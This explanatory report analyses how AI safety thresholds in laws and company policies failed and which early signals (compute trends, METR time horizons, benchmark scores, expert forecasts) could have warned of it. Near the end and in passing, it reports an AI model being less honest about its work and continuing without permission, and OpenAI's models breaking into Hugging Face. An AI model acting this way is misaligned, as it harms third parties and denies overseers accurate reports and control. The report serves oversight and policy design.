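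Whether an event trigger fires still depends on the quantity it measures. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so a trigger based on raw compute would not have fired for the better model. Effective compute should capture the improvement, but the company has to estimate it, and different assumptions about its new methods could put the increase above or below fourfold. The six-month limit in Anthropic's rule partly compensated for this weakness.

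Anthropic's 2026 policy requires the company to publish an analysis in two cases. The first is when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, in which case it has 30 days to publish. Those 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the determination, so a slow determination delays the analysis. A trigger that outsiders can observe would be harder to postpone, and the choice of trigger matters more than the number of days.

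A company's judgement about a threshold can change quickly between reports. Zinner compared successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research, and eight days later it said it had done so. Its next Risk Report was not due until early 2027. Anthropic might have announced this before then anyway, but it had to keep the prospectus accurate, which gave it a reason to publish within days.

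### Expiry dates

A rule with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it, so officials who know about a failure can't keep the rule in place by doing nothing.

The nearest example in the record is the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2026, when the main high-risk rules would have begun to apply automatically. Legislators who wanted a delay had to agree on it before then, and they did so with nine days left. The Commission, which faced no deadline on the compute threshold, left it unchanged. The comparison is imperfect because companies and governments had lobbied hard for the delay.

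An expiry date also favors anyone who wants the rule to lapse. If the EU's threshold had been set to expire in December 2025, governments that wanted fewer duties for their own companies could have ended it by blocking every proposal for a new one. The United States has had no general compute threshold since President Trump revoked Biden's order without a replacement ready.

Legislators could avoid this by choosing a different default. For example, a threshold could stay in force after its expiry date but become stricter, so that the companies it covers would want a prompt decision. Or it could rise by a fixed amount every six months unless officials voted to stop it. Some expiry dates can pass without a decision. For instance, the Commission's power to amend the AI Act's lists renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

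### Thresholds tied to the largest training run

A threshold can also be defined as a share of the largest training run so far, so that it rises as training runs grow, without a vote. Kumar and Manning sketch a version in which a regulator would identify, every three months, the model trained with the most compute so far. Any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of that compute would face extra reporting duties.

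A threshold set relative to the largest model would keep the workload steady. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will be within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute from 2025 to 2028. The number of new models above the EU's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would grow from about 22 in 2025 to about 48 in 2028. A relative threshold using a factor of about three would cover 6 to 8 new models a year, and one using a factor of about thirty would cover 20 to 24.

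Actual yearly counts have varied more than the medians. In the data Kumar and Manning used, the number of models within a factor of ten was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Their 90 per cent interval for 2028 runs from 7 to 35. For 2030, Epoch AI counts only notable models and projects 11 within a factor of ten in the median case, 3 in the conservative scenario and 56 in the aggressive one.

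One very large training run can also move the threshold a long way. At the start of 2025, a tenth of the largest known run was 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and after Grok-3 it was 4.6 × 10^25. A new model as large as GPT-4 or GPT-4o would have been well above the threshold in January and below it in March, with no change in the risk it posed. Kumar and Manning's three-month reset would let developers know the threshold in advance, but it could still change sharply from one reset to the next.

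The regulator also has to know how much compute the largest training run used, and developers increasingly keep this secret. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. If a company has trained a much larger model without disclosing it, a threshold based on public figures is too low. A legal duty to report compute to the regulator would mostly solve this problem.

Even with perfect information, a relative threshold would miss capable models that took little compute to train. DeepSeek's R1 would have fallen just below the January 2025 threshold. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between a relative and an absolute threshold depends on whether the danger comes from a model's distance to the frontier or from its absolute compute. A relative threshold suits the narrower purpose of choosing which new models a small team of regulators should examine first.

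### What frequent reviews cost

Anthropic has already found a three-month interval between evaluations too short. It finished its last evaluations under the 2023 policy three days late, and said the extra time had let its teams get more out of the models and produce better results. The short interval had also led staff to repeat existing tests instead of improving their methods. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

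This is good evidence against running every test four times a year, although it comes from the company that had to do the work. It is weaker evidence against reviewing the threshold that often. Checking a compute figure against a list of new models takes far less work than a laboratory trial, so a regulator could do it every quarter and save the more demanding tests for cases where something had changed. The 2025 trial with novices ran for eight weeks and took another six months to be published, which is too long for a quarterly cycle.

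Frequent changes make planning harder for companies. A large training run takes months, so a developer that starts below a threshold could be above a new one before finishing. Legislators can reduce this problem by applying each new threshold only to runs that begin after it takes effect. When American chip controls imposed a licence requirement on the H20 without notice, NVIDIA was left with stock it could not sell. A published timetable would have let NVIDIA and its customers prepare, but it would also have let Chinese buyers stock up before the restriction began.

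Frequent revision also gives companies more opportunities to loosen a rule. If each review had a one-in-ten chance of weakening a commitment, the chance of at least one weakening over three years would be 27 per cent with yearly reviews and 47 per cent with half-yearly ones. The real chance is unknown, but Zhu's comparison of company policies suggests it is not small. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's first policy promised both to pause if safeguards fell behind and to update the policy regularly. Anthropic kept the pause promise through three updates and removed it in the fourth.

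Revisions can also strengthen a policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to demand outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The July version strengthened one requirement and weakened another. Anthropic must now disclose when it has removed material from a public report, but it must share the complete version with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who held regular clearance.

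A fixed review schedule could make it harder for a company to loosen its policy when convenient, if the schedule also limited when changes could take effect. Anthropic's policy lets the company publish a new version on the day it comes into force. Anthropic was therefore able to exclude insiders from the threats covered by its security standard, eight days before releasing the first model subject to that standard. If the policy had allowed relaxations only at scheduled reviews, with 90 days' notice, Anthropic would have had to argue for the exclusion in February 2025 or release Claude Opus 4 under the old version. Tightening could still take effect immediately, so the notice period would not delay urgent safeguards.

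## Which early signals would have given warning

A measurement gives reviewers who meet on schedule a useful warning if it changes before the threshold fails, is public at the time, and leaves enough time to change the rule. The median time to revise a failed threshold was two and a half months for companies and about fifteen months for governments, so three months' notice may be enough for a company but is rarely enough for a government.

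A useful signal also raises few false alarms. If someone predicted every quarter for three years that a threshold would fail within three months, and it failed only once, eleven of the twelve predictions would be false alarms.

### How soon others catch up

A developer that withholds a model most needs to know how long others will take to build or obtain a similar one. OpenAI had good evidence about this in 2019. It knew roughly what its own training run had cost, and in June Connor Leahy announced that he had trained a full-size copy of GPT-2. His copy was poor, but it showed that a student could get the necessary chips. The Brown students published a working copy in late August, more than two months later.

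The same reasoning would have misled Meta in 2023. Rivals might well have needed months to match LLaMA, but its weights leaked publicly within a week.

A broader version of this signal is the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Epoch AI put the lag at about a year in November 2024 and, using a different measure, at about three months in October 2025. In October 2026, its *Data Insights* estimated the lag for hacking ability alone and found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

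If that lag holds, an open model will match the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in March or April 2027. OpenAI's filters and account checks will not apply to that model. The estimate is rough, because it depends on one open model's test scores, and the new American rule on rented chips may slow Chinese developers down. It still gives governments and software companies a date to prepare for. This method would have helped less with Claude Mythos Preview, because a rival's closed model made Anthropic's restriction obsolete.

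Waiting for evidence of harm gives much less warning. In June and September 2026, Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents and found no detectable increase since the launch of Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face between the two polls, but a survey of the public cannot pick up an attack on one company, however serious.

### Growth in training compute

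For one kind of failure, training compute gave the clearest early warning of any signal. The forecast that a model would cross President Biden's general threshold in October 2024 used a growth rate that Epoch AI published in 2026. But when Biden signed the order, officials could already have made a forecast from researchers' 2022 estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. That rate gives a crossing in mid-December 2024, two months before Grok-3 was released.

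Officials needed the trend in algorithmic efficiency, not just compute growth, to see that capable models could be trained below a threshold. An estimate published in 2022 had better algorithms doubling the effect of compute every nine months, though it was for image recognition. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the trend also held for language models, a developer could match GPT-4 with 10^25 FLOP by January 2024, weeks after EU negotiators agreed on that number as their threshold. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, confirmed that a capable model could be trained with less.

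Recent figures suggest that training runs may grow more slowly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, its share of the world's AI chips will roughly double each year, which cannot continue for long. Kumar and Manning assumed that total computing power would grow about 4.1-fold a year, so the number of models they projected for 2027 and 2028 may be too high.

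Processing speed alone does not measure how well chips run AI models. Epoch AI calculated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips, the features that made NVIDIA's H20 useful for running models. The Bureau of Industry and Security could have used an index like this to spot the problem with its 2023 chip limits, but Epoch AI did not introduce it until November 2026.

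### Test scores on the way up

A test can give warning long before models reach the maximum score. In a survey of predictions for 2025, the median forecast for the best end-of-year score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, was 62 per cent. Epoch AI reports that the best score was actually 82 per cent, by far the largest miss among the tests it compared. Anyone could therefore see in January 2026 that hacking ability was well ahead of expectations. That was three months before Mythos Preview completed Cybench, six months before the Hugging Face breach, and seven months before OpenAI found that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

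Low scores are easy to misread. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits that he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. It helps to convert scores into odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

**Odds = score ÷ (100 − score)**

Before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, was 2 per cent, or odds of 0.02. A year later it was 40.7 per cent, or odds of 0.69, so the odds had risen about 34-fold. Another 34-fold rise would give odds of 23, or 96 per cent, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 per cent in September 2026.

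But the result, and therefore the amount of warning, depends heavily on which point on the chart the forecaster starts from. OpenAI's o3 scored 24 per cent, and a forecaster who started there would have calculated only a 2.2-fold rise during 2025 and predicted about 60 per cent for the end of 2026.

The scores also have to be public to give warning. SecureBio and its partners released the Virology Capabilities Test only in April 2025, when models had already outscored the experts. The next month, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its models had reached its biological threshold. The laboratory trial of novices that summer found that models helped far less in practice than such scores implied, so a rising score may also be a false alarm about the danger.

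### METR's time horizons

A ten-point rise on one test cannot be compared with a ten-point rise on another. METR avoids this problem by measuring difficulty in human working time. It pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines a task's length as the average time taken in their successful attempts. Each model then attempts the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve to the results to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

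A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which models usually finish several times faster. A model's success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

| METR's result published | Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
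|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | above 16 hours |
| November 2026, new tasks | GPT-6 Astra | about one working week |

The length of tasks that AI can complete has grown close to exponentially, and the growth has sped up. In January 2026, METR estimated that this length had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November.

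This makes it possible to estimate when models will outgrow a set of tests. If h is the present horizon, L is the length of the longest test task and d is the doubling time, the horizon reaches L after:

**t = d × log₂(L ÷ h)**

Anthropic's early tests of autonomous research used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. When METR published GPT-5's result on 6 August 2025, the model's time horizon had just entered that range and needed 1.8 more doublings to reach eight hours. That month, Ryan Greenblatt calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025 and 210 days historically. At the faster rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in April 2026, and at the slower rate, in late August.

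Claude Opus 4.6 passed it in February 2026. Even the projection based on the faster rate was two months late, but a company using it would have known in August 2025 that its tests would probably run out within a year. Anthropic first warned publicly that ruling out its AI R&D-4 threshold was becoming difficult in November 2025, three and a half months after the GPT-5 result.

#### Where the tasks ran out

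METR's own tasks became too easy to measure the most capable models soon afterwards. Most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 longest and estimated how long the rest would take. A month later, METR described the larger set as nearly saturated.

By May, only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. The Decoder, a news site, reported that METR would not give precise estimates above that length. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results on new, longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

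For six and a half months, outsiders had no reliable estimate of the time horizon of the strongest models. During those months, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and released the model two days later.

The time-horizon estimates had become unreliable before that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In March METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, and the correction lowered some estimates by 20 per cent.

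The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would move a predicted date by a little over four months, which is tolerable for scheduling a review. A factor of 2.3 is too large an error for deciding whether a particular model has reached a threshold.

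Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases, and some of the early growth looked more impressive than it was.

#### Benchmark tasks and real work

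Critics' more basic objection is that METR's main tasks are tidy and can be marked automatically. METR itself found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would put real work about 18 months behind the benchmark. Naam finds that the gap is growing.

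The November update supports part of this criticism. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work that month, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

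Time horizons would therefore give warning too early for a threshold about replacing a researcher. The objection hardly matters for predicting when a set of timed, automatically marked tests will stop working, because those tests are tidy in the same way as the tasks used to measure time horizons.

### Spending on new kinds of training

After o1-preview appeared in September 2024, developers rapidly increased the compute they used for reasoning training. Progress then sped up, but less than this apparently strong warning suggested. Greenblatt had thought the extra compute might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. He concluded that progress had been around 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump.

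Models passed the eight-hour mark six months later, so the alarm had a basis but came early. A regulator who had tightened a rule in response would have spent those six months defending the decision.

This spending is also hard for outsiders to observe. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for the three months to September 2026, but a total like this doesn't show how much went into each kind of training.

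A related measure gave five weeks' warning before Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated research had been met. On 5 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Anthropic had better evidence internally, and METR had seen it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

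In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the result as progress at about twice its earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR published it only five days before Anthropic reached the same conclusion.

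### Expert forecasts

Forecasts can cover dangers for which nobody has a trend line. The best-documented case is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records), how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change in 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability.

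The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising fivefold to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect that result until after 2030. Working with SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already achieved it in April 2025, within months of the survey. A government that had planned around the forecast would have been more than five years late in preparing for the higher risk.

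Forecasters made the opposite mistake about practical laboratory work. The panel that predicted the results of the 2025 novice trial expected AI to help much more than it visibly did. Superforecasters came closer than specialists in biosecurity or virology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an epidemic. Together, the two exercises suggest that experts expected the test result too late and overestimated how much it would matter in a laboratory.

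On AI progress in general, superforecasters did worst. Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared 18 months of predictions with events in October 2026:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 per cent time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
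| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI researchers made better forecasts than superforecasters but still expected progress to be too slow. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast was that AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that when they said something would happen in six months, it would have been reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

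Todd's forecasts were too low partly because he could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the faster trend and the earlier one. Cotra did something similar in January 2026, when she predicted a 24-hour time horizon for the end of the year. METR measured a 12-hour time horizon within weeks.

Some forecasts have instead been too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, which describes a very rapid advance towards superintelligence. Measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which was revised to about 75 per cent after later data. At 75 per cent, progress that the scenario expects in 12 months would take 16.

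Short-range forecasts were more accurate. In the survey for 2025, the median prediction for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent. A regulator could use one-year forecasts to set priorities, and treat superforecasters' dates for more distant events as deadlines for being ready.

### The EU's forecasting duty

The EU Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to make their own forecasts. Each developer's safety framework defines risk tiers, and the developer must estimate when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other developers. The developer must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

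OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity shows why forecasting when models will reach a risk level could be valuable. If the company had estimated a real chance of reaching Critical in 2026 when it put off specifying that level's safeguards, its staff would have had a strong argument for building secure training systems immediately. OpenAI took a similar step in December 2025, when it began planning as though new models could be High, but that was one level too low to prepare it for Astra.

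The duty has weaknesses as a public warning. Developers give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only where needed to deal with the risk, so outsiders may never see the dates. Signatories review their frameworks at least once a year, but time horizons grow tenfold in a year if they double every 3.6 months. A company also cannot estimate when it will reach a tier that it has not defined.

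### Three signals, checked every quarter

Suppose that since 2019 a small team had met on the first day of every quarter to check three things, using only public information. It would have called for a review of a threshold if:

- someone was openly building an equivalent of a withheld model;
- the trends in training compute and efficiency implied that the threshold would fail within 12 months, or a model was already above it;
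- models' time horizons had reached the length of the tasks used to test for the danger, or their scores on a public test of the dangerous skill were far ahead of forecasts.

The team would have caught six of the 17 thresholds that failed.

| Threshold | What the team would have seen | First alarm | Failure | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Leahy's copy | July 2019 | August 2019 | under 2 months |
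| GPT-3 weights | BLOOM, which its developers trained in public | April 2022 | July 2022 | 3 months |
| US order, biology, 10^23 FLOP | xTrimoPGLM, already six times larger | October 2023 | on signing | 4 weeks before adoption |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | models over the line, and the efficiency trend | January 2024 | December 2024 | almost 12 months |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | GPT-5's time horizon | October 2025 | November 2025 | under 2 months |
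| OpenAI, safeguards during development | Cybench score of 82 per cent | January 2026 | July 2026 | 6 months |

OpenAI would have had more than enough time to extend its monitoring, which took about a month after the breach. The EU would have had almost a year, which is less time than governments usually take. The American biology threshold was the easiest to fix, because officials only had to look up the largest existing model before Biden signed the order.

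The same three checks would also have raised alarms about at least four thresholds that have not failed: California's 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons, and OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. The alarm about California's threshold would so far have been false. In the other three cases, models were approaching the threshold, and Astra later reached OpenAI's Critical level, so a review would have been worthwhile even though the definitions were sound. The checks would probably have performed worse in real use, because anyone who writes rules in hindsight can fit them to known cases.

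Some of the missed failures happened too fast for periodic reviews to catch. NVIDIA offered the A800 a month after the first US limits on chip exports, and someone leaked LLaMA within a week of its release. SecureBio's virology results came out in late April 2025, and in May Anthropic's biology tests could no longer rule out danger. A team that met only in April and July would have missed both as they happened.

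Other failures involved things the team was not measuring. No score or compute figure would have shown that the EU's draft did not provide for models without an intended purpose. The Slovenian officials who chaired the governments' negotiations proposed a text on such models in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The DeepNude app showed in 2019 what nudification tools could do, and it needed no frontier model. Measuring how realistic AI images are would not have helped either. Epoch AI found that American adults correctly identify only 54 per cent of images from recent models, close to chance, but a fake nude harms the person in it whether or not anyone believes it is real.

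GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about its work than earlier models and more inclined to continue without permission. OpenAI didn't track a category for either problem, but found both by comparing the model's behaviour with that of its predecessors. A team could review whole categories in a similar way each quarter, by reading reports of incidents and complaints and checking which existing threshold would have covered each one.
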